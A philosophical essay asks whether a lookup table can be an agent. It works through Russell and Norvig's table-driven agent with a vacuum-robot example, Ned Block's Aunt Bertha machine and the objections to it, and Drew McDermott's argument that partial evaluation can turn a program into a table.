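# Can a lookup table be an agent? Stored answers, learned choice and the threshold for agency

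## What a lookup table is and what calling it an agent would mean

A lookup table is a store of input-output pairs together with a fixed procedure that finds the matching input and returns its output. Much of school arithmetic works this way. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of a pupil who recalls the products of single digits instead of working them out. If she had also memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she would never have to work those out either. Nobody could tell her written answers from those of a classmate who does the multiplication.

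Philosophers and computer scientists have imagined a table that holds the right response to every situation a machine could meet, including conversations. A machine using this table would look like a capable agent as it answered questions, steered around obstacles and completed long projects, but it would only be retrieving stored responses. People disagree about whether such a machine would be an agent and, if not, what it would lack. The debate grew out of an older one about whether machines can think. Most of the literature on lookup tables still concerns thought or intelligence, so applying its arguments to agency requires some care.

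### The mapping and the program

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A "percept" is whatever a system's sensors deliver at one moment, and a "percept sequence" is everything they have delivered so far. The *agent function* is the mapping that assigns an action to each possible percept sequence. It is a mathematical object, with no parts and no speed. The *agent program* runs on a physical machine and produces the actions. Many programs can implement the same function. For example, engineers before the 1970s looked up square roots in huge printed tables, and a pocket calculator gets the same roots from a few lines of code. Another common name for the mapping, however a machine implements it, is a *policy*.

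One of the programs in the chapter, TABLE-DRIVEN-AGENT, takes in one percept and returns one action at each step. It keeps a list of percepts, which starts out empty, and a table that has an action for every percept sequence and is complete before the program runs. Both persist from one step to the next. At each step, the program adds the new percept to the end of the list, looks up the whole list in the table, and returns the action it finds there.

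In lecture notes on the same program, Pollett (2022) suggests thinking of the list as a static variable and the table as a constant. The list grows at every step, which gives the system a memory of what has happened to it, but experience cannot improve its responses because the table never changes.

Russell and Norvig reject the design, but on engineering grounds. Realistic tables would be impossibly large, and even for a small table, the designer has no guidance on how to fill it in. They add that the program still does what its builders want, because it implements the desired agent function.

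### One robot, built three ways

Russell and Norvig's example of a robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the differences. The robot works in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, which gives 4 possible percepts. It has 3 actions: Left, Right and Suck. Suppose it runs for 5 steps, and that dirt may fall at any moment and a passer-by may move the robot to the other square, so any percept can follow any other. Its policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square.

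A table with one row per history needs 4 rows for the first step. Each of those histories can continue in 4 ways, so the second step needs 16 more rows, and the remaining steps need 64, 256 and 1,024. In general the number of rows is the sum of |P|^t for t from 1 to T, where |P| is the number of possible percepts and T the number of steps. Here:

4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364

| Row | Percepts so far | Action |
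|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clean | Right |
| 2 | A dirty | Suck |
| 3 | B clean | Left |
| 4 | B dirty | Suck |
| 5 | A clean, A clean | Right |
| … | … | … |
| 1,364 | B dirty, five times running | Suck |

The rows list only the inputs the robot has received, not what it did. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that in a conversation, the inputs so far already determine every earlier reply, so the table doesn't need to record the replies.

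This policy also fits into a table of 4 rows, one per current percept, because it depends only on the latest reading. But if the owner wants a robot that stays put once it has found both squares clean, the right response to "A clean" depends on what the robot sensed earlier in B, and 4 rows are not enough. Most possible policies also need more than 4 rows. Each row can hold any of three actions, so a 4-row table can express 81 policies, while the full table can express 3 to the power of 1,364, a number with 651 digits.

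The robot can also be built as a *complete table*, meaning a lookup table with an entry for every input history that can occur within a fixed time. It contains all 1,364 rows. If it senses "A dirty", then "A clean", then "B dirty", it consults three rows and performs Suck, Right, Suck. It has no row for a history of six percepts. The imagined table that can hold a conversation needs a time limit too. Aaronson (2011) observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this table is finite because the conversation's length has an upper bound, though it would still be far too big for the observable universe.

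A *memorised responder* stores only some cases and answers a new one with the response to the nearest stored case. Suppose the robot stores 40 of the 1,364 histories and measures the distance between two histories of equal length by counting the steps at which they differ. It then meets "A dirty, A clean, B clean", which it hasn't stored. The nearest stored history is "A dirty, A clean, B dirty", which differs at one step and has the action Suck, so the robot sucks at a clean floor. If the measure instead compares only the latest percepts, four stored cases are enough to reproduce the intended policy on all 1,364 histories, and on the sixth and seventh steps too. Much of a memorised responder's competence can therefore lie in its measure of nearness, which someone looking only at the stored cases would miss.

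A *learned chooser* scores the available options by criteria it has learned and takes the best. Suppose the robot has two criteria, whether an action would remove dirt and whether it would take the robot to the other square. Each criterion has a weight that starts at zero. During practice, the robot earns a point for each clean square at each step, which is one of the performance measures Russell and Norvig consider. A learning rule raises a criterion's weight when actions that satisfy it lead to more points. If practice ends with weights of 1.0 for removing dirt and 0.3 for changing squares, then on a dirty square A, Suck scores 1.0, Right scores 0.3 and Left, which runs into the wall, scores 0. On a clean square A, Suck scores 0, so Right has the highest score at 0.3. On square B, Left and Right swap scores. The policy is the same as before, but the robot stores no list of situations and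 actions.

Complete tables and memorised responders are both *stored-answer systems*, meaning their responses exist before the question arrives. The learned chooser stores weights instead of responses, and it has more processing to do between receiving a percept and choosing an action. This difference is easy to overstate, because the weights are also fixed once practice is over, and together with the scoring rule they determine every action the chooser will take.

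All three robots can therefore share one behaviour while differing in structure. Behaviour here means what a system does or *would do* for each input, and structure means the internal process that makes it do so. A single run doesn't establish a robot's behaviour, because its 5 steps cover only 5 of the table's 1,364 rows, and many policies agree on those 5. But a tester could establish it with 1,024 runs, one for each full-length history, since every shorter history is the beginning of a longer one. (If the robot chose partly at random, each run would need many repetitions.) Russell and Norvig describe this procedure for reconstructing an agent function from outside. It gives the tester a complete table of the robot's behaviour, whether or not the robot has a table inside. Any system with a finite set of histories has a table in the first sense, as a description, but very few such systems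 contain one.

### Loose and demanding senses of "agent"

For Russell and Norvig, an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The complete table qualifies, as the name TABLE-DRIVEN-AGENT suggests, and so do the other two robots. Calling something an agent in this sense implies little about it. Russell and Norvig call the notion "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They say one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", although this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They also hold that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts. A complete table that a designer has filled in has about as little autonomy as a system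 can have, but it is still an agent in their sense.

Philosophers of action usually ask for much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the word's usual narrower meaning is the performance of intentional actions. On the standard theory it describes, something is an intentional action when mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. *Active Inference* (2026) gives the example of someone who turns on the light to get to the fridge because she wants to eat and believes that the fridge is in the kitchen. Her desire and belief both cause the action and explain it.

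The words "in the right way" exclude cases like one from Donald Davidson. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips open. His intention caused the matching movement, yet he did not *do* anything. So the demanding sense already concerns structure, because anyone who accepts the standard theory holds that two identical movements can differ in whether they are actions, depending on how they came about.

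When the robot rolls to the right, the immediate cause in the complete table is a row containing the word "Right". It is hard to point to anything in the machine that would be a desire for clean floors or a belief that B may be dirty. Whether the robot has such a belief remains open, however, because philosophers disagree about what having a belief requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts realists, who require internal states with the right representational content, with instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett, who consider it appropriate to ascribe beliefs when doing so yields successful predictions. The lack of conscious deliberation does not by itself rule out agency either, since defenders of the standard theory do not require it and count an experienced driver's habitual movements as actions.

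Several definitions fall between these two. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whom the encyclopedia's entry discusses, defend a "minimal agency" that requires a system to maintain itself but not to have mental representations, so bacteria qualify and present artificial systems do not. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a way of generating actions, a model of their outcomes, and adaptation, each of which comes in degrees. The complete table clearly has a way of generating actions, but it has no evident place for a model of their outcomes. Whether it adapts depends on whether responding differently to different histories counts as adapting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is stricter. Its five elements include a standing intent and revision in the light of feedback, and on this account a system without them may react, execute, optimise or respond and still not be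 an agent. The table does not qualify because its entries are constant and so cannot be revised.

### Agency, intelligence and consciousness

The lookup table entered philosophy as an objection to a test of intelligence. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Six years later, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that one could in principle build a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible inputs, including past history. The machine would look up each reply in a "dictionary". It would satisfy Turing's definition, they wrote, yet fail to reflect "our usual intuitive concept of thinking". They concluded that a definition of thinking must say something about "the manner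 in which the machine arrives at its responses" (quoted in McDermott). Ned Block independently came up with a similar machine and gave it its first thorough treatment in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which is why many people know the objection under his name.

How much the objection damages Turing is disputable. In his introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland replies that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. A practical criterion only has to hold in the actual world, whereas a definition has to hold in every possible world, including those with room for an astronomically large table. This reply protects the test, but the table can still serve as a thought experiment about what thinking *is*, which is the use that matters for agency.

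In this debate, intelligence means something like what Block calls the possession of thought or reason, not how clever one person is compared with another. Consciousness means having any experience at all, and agency is the capacity to act. The three may well occur together in human beings, but drawing a conclusion about one from an argument about another requires an extra premise. If Shannon and McCarthy are right that the table does not think, then on the standard theory of action it is probably not an agent, because acting for reasons involves combining beliefs and desires in something like reasoning. On the minimal view, the table could still be an agent, because that view counts bacteria as agents and they do not think either. In the loose sense, the table is an agent whether or not it thinks.

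Writers who think more than the loose sense is at stake put the threshold in very different places. Block's psychologism is the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. This suggests that agency too depends on how the answers come about, though McDermott replies that a table could be an intelligent program written out in full. Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. It suggests that an agent is whatever we predict best in that way. Other writers look to compactness, measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write a program down. Some argue that agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like structure somewhere, possibly in the process that filled in the table rather than in the table itself. Others require a system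 to learn and to choose by the effects of its actions, or to have the self-maintaining organisation of a living thing. There may also be no sharp threshold, only a difference of degree between tables and agents.

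## Block's argument that stored answers show only their author's intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argued against behaviourism, the family of views that define mental states by what a creature does or would do. He wanted to show that a machine could respond sensibly to anything anyone said to it and still have no intelligence. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many classes in the philosophy of artificial intelligence now start from his position. Block does not ask whether his machine is an agent. His argument can be extended to agency, but how well this works depends on which of his reasons one relies on.

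### The definition he attacks

Turing's test depends on a human judge, and Block considers human judges unreliable. Some would mark down an intelligent machine for its mechanical style, while others are too easy to fool. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines long, imitates a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

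Block therefore removes the judge. As a large concession to the behaviourist, he supposes that someone has defined in behavioural terms what makes a reply "sensible" given the conversation so far. Intelligence is then "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. He calls it a capacity to include people who could respond sensibly but don't, such as someone who is paralysed or a clever person pretending to be stupid.

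In Block's view, this definition survives the usual objections to behaviourism. A perfect actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any, so pain behaviour isn't enough for pain. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. To refute the definition, Block therefore needs a system that behaves intelligently without being an intelligent actor.

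### Building the machine

A string of sentences is typable if a person could type it in an hour or less. There are only finitely many typable strings, even counting gibberish. A very large and clever team goes through them and keeps those that read as conversations in which the second speaker makes sense, even if the first talks nonsense. The team records these sensible strings on tape.

An interrogator now types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

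In a variant, the machine searches a tree instead of a list. The team writes one reply to every possible opening remark, then one reply to everything the interrogator could say next, and so on. This avoids a lot of duplication. Suppose the interrogator had only two possible remarks at each turn, each side spoke twice, and three replies would be sensible at every point. The string-searcher would store 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 conversations. The tree-searcher would store 2 + 4 = 6 replies, and it would be a complete table because it has one reply for each history of inputs.

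The replies will be more convincing if they all come from one character, so Block suggests that the programmers imagine how his Aunt Bertha would reply if her nephew had sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block renames her Aunt Bubbles and gives some sample replies. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", she might tell him to ask her nephew, the professor. If he types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!", she might say that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

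A commenter posting as NedBlock (2010) argued in an online discussion that the programmers would not have to foresee every idea a judge could come up with. They go through every sequence of letters and spaces that would fit in the time, and at least one of these describes a laser, whether or not anyone on the team had thought of lasers. The programmers do still have to think of each answer.

Typing isn't essential to Block's argument either. The argument needs a finite number of possible inputs, and although sights and sounds don't seem to be finite in number, Block gives two reasons to think they could be. The first is empirical. If a surface over your sense organs rounded off every stimulus, turning a value of .111… into .11, sufficiently fine rounding would make no difference to your brain or your behaviour. The second reason, which he relies on more, is conceptual. Block imagines Martians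 who look, act and even process information much as we do, but whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes, yet there is a finite number of pictures of a given grain, and a finite number of sequences of them in a given time. A grid of 3 by 3 dots, for example, allows 512 pictures and about 134 million sequences of three.

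Programmers could in principle list the sequences and store a movement for each one. The resulting robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation by looking up each movement. The vacuum cleaner with 1,364 rows works the same way, with a much smaller table.

### The toaster, the radio and the chess player

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He supports this with two comparisons.

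If you talk to an intelligent friend over a two-way radio, sensible replies come out of the radio, but nobody credits the radio for them. Block regards his machine as a conduit for intelligence too, except that the machine has its own capacity to reply. The radio lacks that capacity because your friend has to hear each question before answering it, whereas the programmers put everything they contribute on the tape before the conversation begins. Block needs this difference because a machine without the capacity to reply would not be a counterexample to a definition of intelligence as a capacity.

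The other comparison is with Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He lets the first grandmaster open and plays the same move against the second. He then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. You would think him a genius until you learned his method, which he got from a comic book. Block concludes that a performance is misleading evidence of intelligence to the degree that it merely echoes someone else's.

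This principle gives us a reason to stop inferring intelligence from the machine's replies, but it doesn't show that the machine has none. Jones, for example, can think even if his chess doesn't prove it.

In a footnote, Block imagines an identical machine, tape and all, that came together by cosmic accident, so that nobody wrote its replies. He says this machine would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". So clever authors explain why the original machine's replies are good, but not why the machine is unintelligent. People who summarise the argument as "the intelligence is really the programmers'" leave out the simplicity of the processing, which Block treats as decisive.

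### Is every machine's intelligence its programmer's?

Block allows that a programmed machine could be intelligent. He does not rely on the principle that a machine's cleverness always belongs to its makers, which would seem to rule out every programmed machine. If people ever build an intelligent machine, they will presumably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. The intelligence it shows will be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own however hard her parents worked on it. Block's machine is different because when it makes a pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun for that conversation, and the others might say, "Jones thought of that pun—he is so clever."

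This example clearly separates storing a reply from building in a way of finding one, but another of Block's suggestions blurs the distinction. Psychologism is the view that two systems could have exactly the same actual and potential behaviour and yet differ in intelligence. Block admits that he hasn't quite shown this, because he hasn't matched his machine to a real person. He proposes to close the gap by having the programmers work out what Aunt Bertha would say from a psychological or physiological theory of her. But the theory may then produce the pun without any programmer having thought of it or even understood it. Bertha would have thought of it, but the programmers never consulted her. In this version it is hard to say whose intelligence the machine shows, and Block has to rely on the simplicity of the search instead.

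### A new meaning for an old word?

Another objection is that Block changes the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about internal processing. He answers that the ordinary concept already allows that input-output capacities can mislead us, as they do with Jones. He also appeals to Hilary Putnam's view of words for natural kinds, which holds that something can have all the familiar marks of an X without being one, because it belongs scientifically with other things. Fool's gold is a standard example.

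This reply invites a charge of chauvinism. A system that works very differently from us may lack "intelligence", but we lack its "shmintelligence", and ours isn't clearly better. Block agrees that being different from us doesn't make a system unintelligent. If we befriended Martians, enjoyed their films and then discovered that their psychological mechanisms were nothing like ours, it would be crude to conclude that they weren't intelligent. The psychologism he defends claims only that at least one kind of processing can't underlie intelligent behaviour, which leaves room for many kinds that can.

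Block says his machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. He admits he can't say much more about it, but he doesn't think he has to, because one can refute a definition of life that makes paper clips alive without having a better definition.

Block's comparison with paper clips is a little too favourable to him. Everybody agrees that paper clips aren't alive before hearing any theory of life, but McDermott, for one, disputes Block's verdict that the table isn't intelligent. Block has little to offer someone who doesn't share his reaction. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure called "intelligence density", which for a table of m entries with b bits each is log₂ m divided by mb. A table covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary scores about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.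 That is consistent with Block's verdict, but the score is low because the table takes up so much storage, and Block doesn't say that richness is a matter of saving space.

Block is unimpressed by the question of what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his machine. He compares it to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" If they did, and if the word "intelligence" refers to whatever human beings do, he might have to admit that the machine is intelligent. But he thinks common sense and experimental psychology both count strongly against the idea that human beings work that way.

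### The fixed length of the test

The programmers have to know how long the conversation will last, so a critic might want a test that stops at an unpredictable moment. Block replies that people have an upper limit too, since few could keep talking for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred.

The critic can respond that death and boredom are irrelevant, since a person with unlimited memory and no distractions could presumably go on for ever, while the machine would still stop at the end of its tape. Block "cheerfully" concedes this because he thinks it helps his case. To describe the idealised person, the critic has to distinguish the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist can't do that without referring to what is inside the person.

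Suppose the critic assumes away only death from natural causes. Block says that nobody knows whether people would then be capable of unlimited conversation, because if we can't erase long-term memories, we will eventually run out of room for new ones. If people can remember only two hundred years of conversation, the programmers might even join the ends of thousand-year strings into loops, so that the machine could run indefinitely without seeming repetitive to us.

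These are good replies to a behaviourist. But Block's concession doesn't separate tables from agents on the grounds that a real agent's competence has no built-in end, because some lookup tables have no built-in end either. Of the two tables for the vacuum cleaner, the one with 1,364 rows has no entry for the sixth step, but the one with 4 rows, which uses only the current percept, can run until the robot wears out.

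### A computer that calculates particle paths

Block also discusses an imitator that has no stored replies. A behaviourist might amend the definition to require that intelligence avoid an explosive search through possibilities. Block considers this a surrender to psychologism, and also inadequate. To show that the repair fails, he imagines a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It uses Newtonian mechanics to calculate how all these particles would move as the light from a screen reached you, and works out what you would type from the movements of your fingers. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so if it can imitate you for an hour, it may be able to do so for a decade with the same equipment.

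Block thinks this computer isn't intelligent either. When you would be doing philosophy, it is "computing elementary particle trajectories so as to mimic your doing philosophy". He adds versions that simulate your neurons or your psychological mechanisms. In the psychological version, he replaces the computer with a very small man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your mind. When someone asks the robot who your favourite philosopher is, the man, who understands neither the question nor the answer, works out from the manual which sound you would make and has the robot say "Heraclitus".

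This case is much weaker than the one about the tape, because Block can't call the calculation elementary and no programmer thought of the replies. He says only that such machines are "arguably" unintelligent. In another footnote, he justifies his verdict on the small man by saying that the causal relations among the system's states don't mirror those among our mental states. But a manual that always gives the right answer would have to keep track of how your beliefs and moods affect one another, so a defender of the simulation can say that the system's causal relations do mirror ours.

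If Block is right about these machines, intelligent-looking behaviour can be produced without intelligence in more than one way, and he doubts that the unintelligent imitators share any interesting kind of processing. Psychologism then requires looking inside a system but provides no general rule for judging what we find there.

### Ben-Yami's objection

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the tape machine is unintelligent but thinks Block has misidentified the reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing tests, Chinese rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian vagueness and Descartes*, he explains that we know the machine isn't intelligent because it can only reproduce answers that people gave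 it in advance. If they had given it stupid answers, it would have answered stupidly. The experimenter is fooled only because he doesn't know that its linguistic capacities are limited in this way.

Ben-Yami is right that the details of the mechanism hardly matter. We stop being impressed once we hear that something is reciting, whether from tape, cards or a photographic memory. Block himself gives the example of someone who memorises replies in Chinese without understanding the language.

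But recitation is not obviously a kind of behaviour in the relevant sense. The reciter and the thinker would give the same replies to every possible series of remarks, and we can tell them apart only by finding out where the replies came from. Ben-Yami can allow for this, because he doesn't defend classical behaviourism. He holds that the criteria for what someone thinks or wants concern what is or can become public. That includes more than behaviour, and the programmers' work could certainly be public. This may be a good view, but it gives up the definition Block set out to refute, on which a capacity to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence.

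Block's remark about stupid answers also applies to more cases than his argument needs. A learned chooser with bad weights would choose stupidly, and a child whose teachers taught her nonsense would repeat some of it. The tree-searcher is unusual because changing one entry changes only one reply. An experimenter could demonstrate this by tampering with the machine, but she would be demonstrating a fact about its structure.

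The accidental machine causes the most trouble for Ben-Yami because nobody gave it any answers. If it is unintelligent, the reason can't be that it repeats what people gave it. He could say that it still only plays back what is on its tape, but then he would be describing an inner process, as Block does. Or he could accept that the accidental machine is intelligent, but then two machines identical in every part would differ in intelligence because of their histories. I expect most people who share his verdict on the original machine would find that harder to believe than psychologism.

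### Whose reasons does the table act on?

Drawing a conclusion about agency requires extending Block's argument. One short extension starts from his remark, in a footnote, that the machine has no mental states. If that is true, the machine has no beliefs or desires to cause its movements, and on the standard theory of action it never acts. But Block makes this remark only in passing. His examples are meant to show that the machine lacks thought or reason, and someone could accept that while still granting it a few simple beliefs.

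A fuller extension keeps the structure of Block's argument. Suppose agency were the capacity to do something appropriate in any situation. The robot with stored movements has this capacity. If it still never does anything for reasons of its own, the capacity isn't enough for agency.

The standard theory explains an action by a desire and a belief. In Davidson's version, as Berkich sets it out in *Machine Intentions* (2018), both must belong to whoever acts. In the vacuum cleaner's table, the entry for a clean square A is "Right" because the designer wanted clean floors and believed that going right would take the robot to a square that might be dirty. This desire and belief make sense of the robot's movement and are among its causes, but they belong to the designer.

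*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a page from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, has two cases that closely resemble Block's radio and his tape machine, although it doesn't draw the parallel. In the first, the philosopher Susan Wolf imagines an android whose programmer stays connected to it and determines its responses from moment to moment. The page replies that the programmer is really an operator, and that the android's agency is simply the operator's. In the second, a paranoid survivalist called Ted rigs a gun with strings and pulleys to fire when anyone opens his door, then goes to sleep. One could describe this contraption as a lookup table with a single row. If it kills the postman, Ted is the person to lock up, because the contraption's agency is wholly derived from his.

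According to the page, no machine can be an agent, even one that learns from reward and punishment, because every machine is designed and programmed and therefore has only derived agency. Block rejects the same sort of principle for intelligence. He says that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning would have its own intelligence. The question of whom to lock up is also a poor guide to agency, because it concerns blame. A guard dog that bites the postman has acted, even though nobody puts it on trial.

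Berkich gives a better idea of what a machine would need with his example of a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disc. Whoever cuts the notches decides where the car goes. He then imagines a car that notches its own disc when it detects an obstacle, or adjusts the notches according to whether it is getting closer to a goal. Such a car would be using information that no programmer had supplied. A complete table also uses information from its sensors to select a row, so sensing an obstacle isn't enough to distinguish the second car from a table. The car differs because it changes its own instructions, whereas the table's designer has already written down what to do about every obstacle.

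The table can therefore be said to carry out its author's choices, but those choices were conditional. She chose that the robot should turn right if the floor was clean, and she may not know that it was clean at noon on Tuesday, when the robot turned right. People also act on conditional instructions. A sailor might decide in advance what to do for each alarm on her ship and later respond without thinking. She would still be acting for her own reasons, because the plan was hers and served purposes she still has. So storing an answer before the question comes doesn't rule out agency. The objection to the table has to be that it never had any purposes for the stored answers to serve.

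This complaint also applies to the accidental table, but there it can't be that the robot is carrying out its author's choices, because the table has no author. A robot controlled by the particle-path computer is a harder case. No author chose its movements one by one, and the reasons that best explain them are the ones you would have had.

Ben-Yami's views suggest a different answer. In the interview with Marshall, he says that an action is voluntary if you can do it or refrain from it on request, or when given a good reason, and that its mechanism is irrelevant. He doesn't apply this to lookup tables, but a complete table for a talking robot would have entries for requests to stop, and the robot would stop. By this standard, the robot seems to act voluntarily. Ben-Yami could add that it can only reproduce movements that people gave it in advance, but then the accidental table raises the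 same problem for him as before.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) objects to lookup tables without mentioning their authors. Besides a point about size, it argues that a system with a lookup table can only interpolate naively when given unfamiliar data or a new type of goal. This fairly describes a system that memorises responses and uses a crude measure of similarity to choose among them. It doesn't apply to a complete table, which has an entry for every request that could arrive within its time limit, including requests to pursue new goals.

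Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count a disposition to give fixed responses to stimuli as the most basic form of agency, but they note that nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches have it too, and that we don't credit these with much agency. More developed agents can, for example, represent their surroundings, form expectations and learn when an expectation fails. Chai and Railton think we can say that a system solves its own problems partly because it keeps adjusting to differences between what it expected and what happened. Otherwise its problems are solved for it "by chance or external manipulation". Block's accidental machine would fall under chance and his original one under external manipulation, so this standard explains what is wrong with both. Applying it still requires us to look inside the machine, because a complete table could contain exactly the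 movements of a robot that adjusts when surprised, without ever having expected anything.

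## McDermott's argument that a table can be an intelligent program written out in full

Block's verdict depends on how little the machine does when it searches its tape. McDermott thinks we should compare a person with the whole machine, including its table, because the search procedure is only a small part of it. He argues that if a computer program could think, ordinary programming techniques could rewrite it step by step as a table that gives the same replies, and nobody could say at which step the thinking stopped.

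McDermott writes about intelligence and mental states, not agency, but the mental states he has in mind include beliefs and desires. On the standard theory of action, his argument therefore applies to agency more directly than Block's does.

### Which tables count

McDermott begins with three ground rules. The first is that the table must be exhaustive, with an entry for every conversation that could occur. It is tempting to save space with tricks. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An exhaustive table needs one branch for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio, although the branches are otherwise alike. A programmer could merge them by storing the name in a memory location and inserting it when the judge asks. But then the machine keeps track of the name much as any other program would, and it is no longer obviously trivial. Block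 suggested combining a few trees with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's, to which McDermott replies that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Someone who adds enough tricks to sustain a good conversation has done serious research in artificial intelligence, and can't assume that the result is as stupid as a list. (By his estimate the full tree has about 10 to the power of 17,500 nodes, so a few tricks would hardly shrink it.)

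The second rule excludes the table Block described, whose authors thought up every reply. McDermott's reason is that a contestant must not be a conduit for someone else's mental states, and he uses a series of cases to show that this table is such a conduit. In the first case, an actor sits at the other end of the line and answers as Aunt Bertha. Entering this actor as a computer would be cheating. In the next case, there is one actor for every remark the judge could type next. Each actor records what Bertha would say to one remark, and when the judge types, the machine plays the matching recording. The actors then prepare for the next remark. The judge is still talking to actors, over a line with a delay. A larger troupe could stay two remarks ahead of the judge, then three, and eventually a whole hour, and by then the recordings make up Block's table. McDermott finds no credible boundary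 along the way at which the judge stops communicating with the actors.

Block could point to a boundary, since nothing the judge types ever reaches his machine's authors. In McDermott's chain this becomes true only at the end, because actors who are two or three remarks ahead still learn which branch the conversation has taken. But this boundary probably doesn't matter much. Once there are recordings, every actor answers a remark before the judge has typed it, and the judge affects only which replies the actors prepare next.

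The third rule is to leave open the possibility of a program that accurately models a person's mind, except perhaps for conscious experience, which McDermott sets aside. Much of cognitive science assumes that such models are possible, and he doesn't see how psychology could be a science if even the most detailed model of a brain always left out something crucial. Someone who is already sure that no program could have a mind also doesn't need a lookup table to argue for that view.

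### A conversation tree is a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines its next state and output from its current state and input. The rule is a function T: S × I → S × O, where S, I and O are the sets of states, inputs and outputs. Block's conversation tree fits this description. Each point where the machine waits for the judge is a state, the judge's remark is the input, and the tree supplies the reply and the next state. The machine never returns to an earlier state, because every remark takes it further down the tree.

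McDermott points out that any computer running for a limited time goes through a finite number of states. A program complex enough to model Aunt Bertha would almost certainly never be in the same state twice, if only because it would remember what the judge had already said. Its possible histories over an hour therefore form a tree as well, so the table's tree may be less trivial than it sounds.

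A drawing of the tree shows the order of the states but does not specify how the machine gets from one to the next. For example, 11 bits can uniquely label each of the vacuum cleaner's 1,364 histories. Those bits could be an arbitrary serial number or a record of what the robot has sensed, from which a circuit computes the next action. McDermott suggests that in a conversational machine the bits could encode that the topic is the weather and that the judge is called Pradeep, or they could be the weights of a neural network.

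So nobody can show that a machine is unintelligent just by drawing a tree of everything it might do. But Block also specified a tape and a search, and McDermott accepts that his first argument does not rule out that this particular machine is trivial.

Before giving his second argument, McDermott responds to an analogy from the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. They liken the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott calls this misplaced anthropomorphism because it imagines a person doing the job of one part of a computer, then attributes that person's ignorance to the whole computer. Computers constantly look up instruction codes in tables, whatever program they are running. If the table that plays Aunt Bertha remembers anything, it remembers the judge asking three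 arithmetic questions. It doesn't remember consulting a list, just as people don't remember sending signals from one part of the brain to another.

### Turning a program into a table

In his second argument, McDermott takes partial evaluation, a common compiler technique, to an absurd extreme. A compiler translates programs into a form a machine can run, and many compilers also make them run faster without changing their results. Partial evaluation does this by carrying out in advance any operation whose inputs are already available.

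A small program shows how it works. Suppose a vacuum cleaner can sense whether the floor is dirty but not which square it is in. It starts in square A, nobody moves it, and it keeps a note of its position. It runs for two steps:

```
where = A
repeat 2 times:
    read floor
    if floor is dirty:   Suck
    else if where is A:  Right, then where = B
    else:                Left, then where = A
```

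The compiler first replaces the loop with two copies of its contents. It then applies what McDermott calls input anticipation. The first reading can only be clean or dirty, so the compiler makes a branch for each. On the clean branch the note is A, so the compiler can perform the test itself, keep only the action Right, and change the note to B. On the dirty branch it keeps Suck and leaves the note at A. It handles the second reading the same way inside each branch. Finally, it flattens the branches into a single list and deletes the note, since no remaining instruction uses it.

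| Readings so far | Action | Note at that moment (deleted) |
|---|---|---|
| clean | Right | A |
| dirty | Suck | A |
| clean, clean | Left | B |
| clean, dirty | Suck | B |
| dirty, clean | Right | A |
| dirty, dirty | Suck | A |

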